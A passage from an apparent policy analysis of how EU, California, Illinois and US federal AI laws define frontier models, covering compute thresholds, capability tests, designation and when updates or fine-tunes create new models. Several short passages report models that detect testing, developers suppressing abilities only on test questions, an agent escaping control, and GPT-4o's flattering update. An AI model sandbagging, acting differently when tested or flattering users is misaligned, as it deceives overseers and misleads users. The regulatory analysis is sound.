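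A could also make two copies of M after pre-training and train them separately, one in conversation and the other in coding. If it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on each, each copy would total 9 × 10^25 FLOP and neither would be a frontier model under the American laws. If A then merged them, the merged model's training would total 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, counting the shared pre-training once. The American texts have no rule for merged models, so A could dispute whether the merged model had crossed the threshold.

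### The argument for a compute threshold

The case for defining frontier models by compute is that developers can measure it early and cannot easily fake it, and that it tracks capability well enough to serve as a proxy.

Early measurement was easier to defend when pre-training made up nearly all training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that its share was 90–99% when the EU was drafting its AI Act. A developer that planned 7 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training could then expect a total of at most 7.8 × 10^25, which is below 10^26. But M's pre-training makes up only 64% of its total, and A may decide late in the project how much reinforcement learning to add, depending on how well it is working.

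The laws partly deal with this by taking the developer's intent into account. The FRONTIER Act covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, and California's law refers to the compute that a developer has used or intends to use. A was therefore training a frontier model from the first day of pre-training if it planned all the reinforcement learning from the start, but not if it added the last part on impulse. The compute is the same in both cases, so an official would need A's internal plans to tell them apart. The premise still holds for a developer with a fixed plan, but the compute figure is less objective than it first appears.

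*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers training compute harder to manipulate than the number of parameters or the size of the dataset. A developer that hid a large run would also have to hide a lot of chips. But checking a developer's figure requires access to its records. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and outside estimates can be far off. In a LessWrong comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the user Vladimir_Nesov recalled guessing that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations to pre-train. After Anthropic said more about its training, the same commenter used a quarter of that figure, which moved the estimate from above the American threshold to below it.

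A threshold may be easy to avoid even if the reported number is hard to falsify. A developer can openly distil a model, stop a training run early or buy better data, and then report an accurate number below the threshold.

The third premise, that compute tracks capability, is the most important. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws around the world assumed more advanced AI would come from larger pre-training runs, at a time when companies were turning to other methods. One such method is letting a model reason for longer before it answers. This takes compute each time someone uses the model, and none of that compute counts as training.

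### Frontier models below 10^26

Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a disclosure in Kaplan's article. Some of these models advanced the frontier of capability, and many were well below that threshold. This is the strongest evidence against using compute as a stand-in for capability. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, so it counts compute in roughly the same way as the American laws.

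Kaplan attributes recent progress more to better algorithms than to larger runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if nothing restrained the pace of its research. Compute would still matter a great deal for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but the size of a single run would be a poor indicator of the resulting model's capabilities.

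Multiplying a model's training compute by the efficiency of the methods behind it gives a rough measure of its capability. If new methods are three times as efficient, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26, and another threefold gain brings it down to 3.3 × 10^25. Vladimir_Nesov guesses that methods which became available during 2026 gave about a threefold gain. After one or two such gains, a fixed threshold would no longer cover models at a level of capability it used to cover.

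The disclosure does not establish that Anthropic's strongest models are below the threshold, because "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir_Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, took more than 10^26 operations to train. If that is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses those just below them. That would be a smaller failure, but a law aimed at models that advance the frontier should cover them regardless of how much compute they took to train.

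The effect of a 10^26 line in a law depends on whether each duty applies to developers or to particular models. A company that has trained even one model above the line is a frontier developer, and remains one when its next model is below the line. But many duties apply to particular models. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's safety framework to apply to "each frontier model", so the company could leave out a capable model that is below the line. The bill also defines reportable safety incidents largely by reference to frontier models. If an agent escaped its developer's control while running on a model below the line, the loss of control would not be reportable, at least on a plain reading.

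According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. A law that relies on this threshold would not cover a company with no model above it, even if the company's models were among the best in the world.

Anthropic supported California's law with the 10^26 threshold and called it a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

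A lower compute threshold would cover many of the models that the current one misses, but it would also cover more that pose no unusual danger. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Anthropic's proposal reduces this problem by exempting smaller companies. Lowering the threshold would also help only temporarily, because if methods keep improving, capable models will eventually fall below 10^25 FLOP too.

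This also weakens the more modest argument for compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a threshold only to identify potentially risky models that deserve a closer look. Officials would ask for notification first and decide on safeguards after evaluating the model. That is sensible if the threshold catches too many models, since evaluation can clear the harmless ones, but nobody is required to evaluate a risky model that the threshold misses.

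### Who can move the line

Someone needs the power to change a threshold that will go out of date. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10^25 figure and add benchmarks and other indicators as technology develops. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The official would review the threshold at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

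The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, even though its criteria could support either change. Under those criteria, the Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models whose developers' activities present catastrophic risk, and must consider advances in both hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because it lets more companies train harmless models above it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let companies train dangerous models below it. An Under Secretary who accepted Kaplan's finding could only leave the threshold unchanged and ask Congress for a new law.

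The restriction probably reflects an earlier worry that many ordinary models would soon exceed any fixed threshold. Epoch AI concluded from its projections of model counts that regulators would have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This keeps the category small but makes it more likely to miss capable models. One company's enormous run would raise the threshold for everyone, including a competitor that had found a way to train an equally capable model with less compute.

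A compute threshold can cover too many models while missing some important ones, because the number of operations used to train a model is an increasingly poor guide to its importance.

California's legislators had considered a remedy in 2024. The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model would have in 2024. As training methods improved, the second test would have covered models trained with less and less compute.

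The final version dropped this test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. A model had to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds to be covered, so models trained with well over 10^26 operations could have escaped regulation as compute became cheaper. The priority had shifted since the May version from not missing dangerous models to not burdening cheap ones. From 2027, a regulator could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold.

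Even a flexible power to update the definition has legal limits in the United States. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that express permission to update a compute threshold might not let an agency use a different factor instead. If training compute stopped being informative, changing the threshold would not fix the definition. Congress could grant broader permission, but that would leave more of the decision to officials and invite a different legal challenge.

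### Testing what a model can do

Rules can instead measure capability directly. The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed "the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so the definition doesn't need to be amended to keep up.

The EU AI Act's test of whether a model matches "the most advanced" models is hard to apply. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks, Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. It is unclear whether a gap of two or three points still counts as a match. 机器之心 also reports that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3. If "the most advanced" models include that one, arguably none of the three public models matches them. A court would probably avoid a reading that exempted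 all three, because it would defeat the purpose of the Act, but the wording leaves the standard open. In most cases the Commission doesn't have to settle this question, because the Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

Scores also depend on test conditions. Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one, so the scores are not strictly comparable. A regulator would have to specify which tools and settings testers use and how much effort they put into drawing out a model's abilities. The results would also come too late for duties that begin during training.

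A developer could try to avoid a capability threshold by testing its model half-heartedly or training it to do badly on particular questions. Kaplan thinks that broad measures of a finished model are fairly hard to game in this way. Customers pay for capability, so a company that weakens its model loses sales, and one that only pretends to weaken it has to lie to auditors.

OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pre-training loss. Developers can measure loss, like compute, before reinforcement learning begins, and it also reflects better data and algorithms, which a count of operations ignores. But customers do not choose models by their loss, and a developer could easily make it look worse without harming the finished model, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of the run.

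Loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on the capability index (137 against 149), so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan's argument about gaming is weaker for narrow tests of dangerous abilities. Few customers pay for help with pathogens, so a developer could suppress that ability at little commercial cost. This would be a success for the law if the suppression were thorough, but it would mislead officials if it only worked on the test questions. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 scored highest on this among four recent Claude models, and Kaplan treats that as a reason for caution about its good results on alignment tests.

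A rule can define the systems it covers by listing traits, without comparing models with one another. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* said the bill would criminalise today's AI.

The charge is serious because the bill imposes a ban, and an over-inclusive definition does the most harm in that kind of rule. Whether a trait covers current systems depends on how much of it the law requires. AI already helps develop its successors at Anthropic, so if the trait is the ability to contribute to AI research, it would cover systems in use now. Far fewer systems, and perhaps none, would be covered if the trait is the ability to carry out the whole process without human direction.

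Supporters of the bill could answer that a ban on precursors has to apply before superintelligence exists, so some overlap with current systems is intentional. That position is coherent and fits a bill that would also pause advanced AI development, but supporters who take it would be conceding *Reason*'s factual point. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would reduce the overlap, but lawmakers would still have to specify how much human involvement keeps a project legal.

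### Letting an official decide

Designation is useful for the models that a general test misses. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can place a model in the most advanced class on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

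- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or estimates based on cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text and images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high from 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

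The list mixes causes of capability, direct evidence of it and the scale of use. Scale of use has little to do with being at the frontier, but a moderately capable model with a hundred million users could do more harm than a more capable one in a laboratory. A's small distilled model is far below 10^25 FLOP, but it could still qualify if the Commission pointed to its benchmark results and a large number of users.

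The Act gives no weights for the criteria, so a provider cannot work out in advance how the Commission will decide. It can still see what the Commission will consider and argue each point, and it can ask for a fresh assessment six months after the decision if it has new reasons. The main drawback is the time the Commission needs to learn about the model, gather evidence and make a decision. The developer may already be replacing the model with the next version by then.

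Under the US order of 2 June 2026, the NSA director uses a classified test to decide which models fall under the federal early-access arrangement. There are reasonable arguments for keeping the test secret. Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can break into computer systems may reveal which weaknesses worry the government. Developers who knew the questions could also train their models to fail them. And an intelligence agency may know about threats that it cannot describe in a public rule.

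The drawback is that a developer cannot check whether its model qualifies until an official tells it. It can't plan its release around a test it can't see, or show that the agency treated a competitor's similar model differently. Outsiders have even less information. If the test became outdated, as the 10^26 threshold has begun to, the public would have no disclosure like Kaplan's to reveal it.

The government could publish which abilities count toward designation and what level triggers it, and classify only the test questions and the underlying intelligence. Schools similarly publish a syllabus but not the exam paper. A developer whose model was near the threshold would still face some uncertainty about designation, but it would know the threshold's purpose.

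*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes another role for officials, based on chemical regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country, and treats any substance not on the list as new. An AI law could similarly treat a model as frontier until regulators understood what it could do. This would direct their attention to models with unfamiliar risks, whatever their training compute. But another rule would need to cover any model that was no longer new but that officials knew could help someone build a weapon.

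## When a checkpoint or an update counts as a new model

In the invented case, after company A's first weekly update to M, customers are using parameters that did not exist when A assessed M for release. Whether M is still legally the same model depends on the jurisdiction. The EU treats everything A does to M as part of a single model's lifecycle. California requires a new report when A has changed M enough, and lets A decide how much change is enough.

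### One model for life in the EU

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models". M's checkpoints, the partners' version and the weekly updates are therefore all one model. A separate rule covers changes by another company, such as B's fine-tuning.

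The provider's duties last as long as the model does. A has to keep M's technical documentation up to date and keep applying its copyright policy. Because M is in the most advanced class, A also has to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously, which can mean routine checks with more thorough work at regular intervals and before important decisions. After a weekly update, A may have to correct the existing documentation but does not have to start a new file.

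This rule is hard to evade because A gains nothing by calling a new model an update, or the reverse. It also means no one has to determine when one model ended and the next began.

Whether there is a new model is less clear when the provider trains a second set of parameters. Suppose A trains a small model from scratch on text that M wrote. The small model is downstream of M's pre-training, which suggests that it is legally part of M. But its own training fits the Commission's description of a large pre-training run. If the small model is part of M, it belongs to the most advanced class even though its training compute is far below the threshold. If it is a separate model, it has only the ordinary duties unless the Commission designates it. The first reading seems stronger, because distillation is part of the reason the Commission reads "model" broadly.

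Further pre-training raises a similar doubt. If A trained M's 500 billion parameters on another 10 trillion tokens, that would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold. The training would start from M's parameters, so it looks like a continuation of M's lifecycle, but A could also describe it as a new foundational run. If A merged M with a model from a different pre-training run, the result would have two starting points, and the guidelines' account of the lifecycle leaves open which model's lifecycle it would continue.

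Versions built from the same pre-training run can also differ greatly in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have matching pre-training loss, so they may have come from the same run. If they did, the Commission would count them as one model, although o1 was much more capable and OpenAI sold it as something new. The continuous duty to assess risks would still apply to o1, but its release would not change the number of models on the register.

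Counting all versions as one model can also postpone a provider's duties. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines, providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models comply if they were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. If A had first sold M in July 2025, it would seem to have until August 2027 to comply. By then, customers would be using a version more than a hundred updates after the original. A rule that counted large updates as new models would have ended that grace period much sooner.

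The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The Commission has promised to revise the guidelines as technology and the market change. In April 2026, its questions and answers still described the July 2025 version and mentioned no revision.

### Reports on "substantially modified" models

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not define "new" or "substantially modified".

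Instead, each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that includes its test for when a model has changed enough to need a report. It may change the test later, but it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to write down a test.

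The case for leaving the test to developers is reasonable, because they know what their updates do and a definition that legislators wrote in 2025 might fit the updates of 2027 badly. But two companies can then make the same change and reach different conclusions about whether to report it, and it is harder to catch a company breaking its own test if the test is vague.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, serves as the company's framework under the California law but gives no separate test for when a model is substantially modified under that law. It does explain when OpenAI will update its report on a model, but it applies those triggers only to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI might argue that the triggers also work for California's law, since it sells much the same models in both places, though the framework doesn't say so.

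Even when a test exists, a company and its critics can disagree about how it applies. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had broken the California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards from its own framework. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them because the model lacked long-range autonomy. It also said that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was among those who disputed OpenAI's reading. The disagreement was about safeguards, but a test that a company wrote for its own updates would be open to the same kind of dispute.

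The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version one chamber sent to the other, uses nearly the same words. It requires reports on new and "substantially modified" frontier models but does not define the second term. From 2028, it also requires an annual audit of compliance with the whole section, including the duty to report. An outsider would therefore at least see whether the developer had applied its test for substantial modification consistently. Anthropic's proposals for a transparency law also use the phrase "substantially modified".

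The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing model weights and adding a new feature, none of which requires changing the model's parameters.

It makes sense to include such changes. If A published M's weights, anyone could remove the trained refusals, and M would become more dangerous even though A had not changed the weights. But the definition omits changes in what the model can do. Suppose an update made M much better at breaking into computer systems, and A kept selling it in the same app with the same features and customers. At least on a plain reading, A would not have changed how M is deployed. A would then have to report the update only if it made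 M "new", which the bill does not define. An official could argue that a new ability is a new feature, but that stretches the ordinary meaning of "feature".

The bill also uses "substantial modification" inconsistently. Its rule for counting training compute treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as kinds of substantial modification, and a court would have trouble applying the deployment definition there. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue criteria, which could clear up some of this but must stay within the statutory definition. The definition matters because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as another violation. Congress could fix the definition by adding changes in a model's capabilities or behaviour to the list.

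### A year of small updates

Suppose each of A's weekly updates takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 0.2% of the compute that went into M. No single update seems large enough to produce a new model. That leads to an awkward argument:

1. The version that A first released is M.
2. If a version is M, then the version one small update later is also M.
3. So however many small updates A makes, the result is M.

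Philosophers call this a sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap never turns it into something else, but removing all the grains does. After a year, A's updates add up to about 9% of the original compute. After ten and a half years they would equal it, and hardly anyone would then call the result the same model just because each update was small.

The Commission in effect accepts the conclusion. M remains the same model, and the law's duties focus on keeping its assessment current. A legislature could instead reject the second premise by setting a line, for example by treating the update that takes the total past 10% as creating a new model. The line would be arbitrary, but so is a voting age of 18, which people accept. The usual objection to arbitrary lines is that cases just either side are alike, but this matters less when the only consequence of crossing the line is another report.

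A third solution is to ask whether two versions differ materially, rather than whether they are the same model. If version 1 is the same model as version 2, and version 2 is the same model as version 3, then versions 1 and 3 are also the same model. But versions 1 and 3 can differ materially even if neither differs materially from version 2, because immaterial differences can add up to a material one. A rule of this kind must therefore specify which earlier version to compare a new one with.

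A numerical example shows how much this matters. Suppose A tests M on 500 questions about a dangerous skill, and M gets 40% right when A first assesses it. Each weekly update adds 0.2 percentage points on average. If each answer is partly a matter of chance, the difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 3.1 points:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 500 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 500) ≈ 0.031

Whether A notices the improvement depends on which earlier version it uses for comparison. Testing against the previous week's version will almost never detect a gain of 0.2 points. The same test against the version A originally assessed would show a gain of two standard errors after about 32 weeks, and of more than three after a year.

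Some texts already use the right point of comparison. SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would waive some requirements if the developer foresees no "material difference" in capabilities or risks between its model and one that it has previously evaluated. Because the comparison is with an evaluated model, A could not escape the requirements by comparing each week's version with the last. The European Commission uses a related test for a provider that has persuaded it that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission again if any of the facts on which that decision relied change substantially.

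### Possible tests of sameness

Lawmakers can use several features to count models or to decide when a model has changed enough to count as new. The table applies four of them to things A might do to M. The compute column uses one-third of the original training compute, a fraction borrowed from the Commission's approach to changes by other companies.

| What A does | Identical weights | Shared ancestry | Compute added | Measured behaviour |
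|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores M's parameters less precisely | New | Same | Same | Usually the same |
| Makes one weekly update | New | Same | Same | Usually the same |
| Makes 52 weekly updates | New | Same | Same | Depends on the tests |
| Distils a small model from M | New | Probably the same | Unclear | New |
| Gives M a tool for running code | Same | Same | Same | Probably new |

Identical weights are the easiest criterion to check. A can compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file that holds the weights, and changing any one of the file's billions of numbers will almost certainly change the hash. A changed hash would not work as a trigger for duties, because every weekly update would then count as a new model. It also wouldn't detect the tool for running code, which changes what M can do without changing the file. A hash is better suited to proving that customers received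 the same version that somebody tested.

The Commission's criterion, shared ancestry, can be applied using only the developer's training records. It works well for deciding who is responsible and which documents belong together, but it is nearly useless for deciding when to test again, because every later version counts as the same model.

The compute used in an update is easy to add up, but it is a poor guide to the update's effect. A short fine-tuning run can make a model refuse dangerous requests or stop refusing them, while a much longer one may only improve its grammar in a few languages. With a limit of one-third, A could keep updating M for three and a half years before the result counted as a new model.

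Behaviour is the criterion closest to what regulators care about, and unlike the others, it can reflect the addition of a tool or the removal of a filter. Testing behaviour has the weaknesses of any capability test, and a further weakness specific to updates is that developers find only the changes they have thought to look for.

The remaining option is to rely on the developer's own model names, which it can choose for marketing reasons. A law might reasonably require a report whenever a company announces a new model, but it should not excuse a large change from reporting because the company kept the old name.

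A rule needs to use more than one of these features. Ancestry seems best for deciding which record an update belongs in, and hashes for identifying versions within that record. Behaviour, compared with that of the last assessed version, seems best for deciding when A has to assess M again.

### Different behaviour under one name

A model's behaviour can change substantially while its name stays the same. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. It praised poor ideas, agreed with people's doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout.

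According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that together these changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024.

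A rule about catastrophic risk would probably not have caught this, because flattery is not an ability to make weapons or attack computers. A threshold for added compute would very likely have missed it too. The example supports testing behaviour before each update, but it also shows that a developer can run many tests on a changed model and still release it without having measured its main fault.

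Outsiders can detect some changes by sending a service the same questions at different times. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of answers to programming questions that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop in programming came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the study had found a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Either kind of change can break a customer's software, but the distinction matters more to a regulator, because a large change in test scores may not reflect any change in what a model could help someone to do.

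In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested for any difference in a model's answers, whether or not it affected quality. They ran the same prompts through commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models and through the weights Meta had published, then used a statistical test to compare the answers. The answers from 11 of the 31 services did not match those from Meta's weights. With an average of only ten answers per prompt, the test had a median chance of about 77% of detecting the alterations the researchers had made on purpose, such as storing the weights less precisely.

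Some services report the probability that the model gave to each possible next token. In 2025, Timothée Chauvin and colleagues requested a single token many times and averaged those probabilities, which let them detect as little as one step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier monitoring methods. An official could use this method to check whether A had updated M on a day when A reported no update. It would not show whether the update mattered, and it only works on services that disclose the probabilities.

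These methods are most useful for checking whether a developer ran its safety assessments on the version it released. A public example of a mismatch between versions came in April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people could not download. The version they could download came 32nd when the site ranked it.

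Testing one version and releasing another inflates a model's reputation on a leaderboard, and in a safety assessment it may lead to a false conclusion about danger. If A tests a checkpoint on Monday and trains it for three more days before release, the released version may have abilities that the testers never saw. A might also test M with all its filters in place and then release a version without some of them, so the test results would overstate the protection. Investigators who look into an incident months later also need to know which version was running at the time and whether A kept a copy.

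Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act requires a transparency report to identify the checkpoint the developer tested. California requires the release date and the results of assessments, but nothing that ties those results to particular weights. Both could require hashes of the tested and released versions and a short account of any changes between them. This would take the developer almost no work and let an auditor see at once whether the results applied to the released model.

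### Deciding when to test again

If M counts as a single model in the EU, A needs another way to decide when its old assessment has expired. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers may follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has two levels of testing. Providers run the lighter tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. A trigger point may depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, how much compute the model may use to answer, or what tools it has.

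The second level is a full assessment. The provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must do this before the model goes on the market, and again under certain conditions, chiefly when it has good reason to think that its earlier justification no longer holds. If the provider deliberately made the change that triggered the new assessment, it must finish that assessment before customers get the change. It need not repeat parts of the old assessment that are still valid.

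For A, this could mean running automatic tests on each weekly update and doing a full assessment only when the results, or something else A learns, cast doubt on the previous one. This approach is sensible, but its weakness is that A chooses both the trigger points and the automatic tests, so undemanding tests would seldom lead to a full assessment.

OpenAI's framework follows the Code closely but is less strict about the lighter tests. The Code commits providers to running them throughout the model's life, whereas OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" do so, and that releasing an updated model may trigger them. For its most capable models, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the report. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, which is the right baseline for catching gradual change. It also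 makes an exception if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Applying that exception requires someone to tell a new model from an update of the old one, but under the Commission's lifecycle rule, the more capable model might count as a later stage of the old one.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) dealt with the sorites problem more directly. It called for a new assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods) of the last model Anthropic had fully assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A's updates show why the second condition was needed. With no gain in efficiency, M would take about 32 years to reach four times its original compute, whereas the six-month condition would require a new assessment after 26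 updates.

Anthropic has since changed its system. Under the July 2026 version, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, rather than one for each new model. The report covers all the models it has released to the public and some that it uses only internally. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The advantage of a regular schedule is that nobody needs to decide what counts as a new model, and slow drift can go unexamined for six months at most. But the separate analysis depends on capability, so an update that made a model more willing to help with an attack, but no more capable, would not trigger one and might not be examined until the next report.

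Medical regulators can also approve changes before the developer makes them. Retraining software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans may improve it, but a US manufacturer ordinarily needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

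The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. A change that the provider planned and documented at the original assessment does not count as a substantial modification. The Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models, although A's weekly updates are much more regular than most changes to medical software and would be easy to describe in advance.

A plan for M might allow weekly updates of up to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, as long as each version's results on tests of dangerous abilities and refusals stayed within set limits. A would compare each update with the last fully assessed version and return to that version if the update failed. The plan would not cover adding tools, publishing weights or removing filters. Regulators would see the limits before A had a commercial reason to loosen them, and A would know in advance which updates it could make without asking.

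The comparison with medicine has limits. A stroke detector has one intended use, and its maker can check each version against scans with known diagnoses. M has thousands of uses, and no set of tests covers them all. The FDA can also reject a weak plan, while California's law gives no official the power to approve a framework before a developer relies on it. Even an approved plan would depend on its list of tests, so OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have passed any plan without a test for flattery.

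## When another company changes the model

Company B fine-tunes M with 5 × 10^21 FLOP and sells the result to its own customers. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, modifying or fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the company that made the change becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use the term "downstream modifier" for a company that changes someone else's model and is not acting for the original provider. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

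### The one-third rule

The Commission presumes a significant difference when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A trained M with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the line for M is

1.1 × 10^26 / 3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP

B's fine-tuning is about 1/7,300 of that. B used 1.7 billion tokens, and to reach the threshold it would have to train all of M's 500 billion parameters on about 12 trillion.

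Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the Commission provides a fallback for a modifier that cannot know or estimate the original figure. The modifier instead compares its own compute with a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. B is also below the first of these figures, by a factor of about 670. Oddly, a company that made a larger modification to M, using 10^25 FLOP, would be a provider if it could not know or estimate A's training compute, but not if A disclosed it.

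The line is relative because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. If the modifier trains every parameter, the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D has the same P for both companies, and the ratio of their compute is simply the ratio of their training tokens:

(6 × P × D_modifier) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_modifier / D_original

So the rule's threshold is roughly a third of the data the original developer used. This treats large and small models alike, but it doesn't account for what the data contains.

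A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model enough to cross the threshold has fairly narrow duties. Its documentation need only describe the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need only cover the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for models of that class, including notifying the Commission. The Commission argues that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how so large a change would affect the risks. The company would still have to assess a model whose original training data it had probably never seen.

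It may also be unclear which company modified the model. If B sends its data to A and the training runs on A's servers, A keeps control of the weights. The Commission treats this control as an important factor, so A might count as the modifier. B's fine-tuning would then be part of M's lifecycle, just as A's own weekly updates are.

The rule has a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the threshold, but the second company is not a provider because it used only 22% of the original compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a similar manoeuvre, in which a developer fine-tunes an existing model to avoid a threshold that the combined compute would exceed. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, report that the Commission's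 AI Office proposed a second test during its consultation, which would also have made a modifier a provider if its work took the combined total past 10^25 FLOP. The Commission left this test out of its final rules on modifiers.

### How much a small change can do

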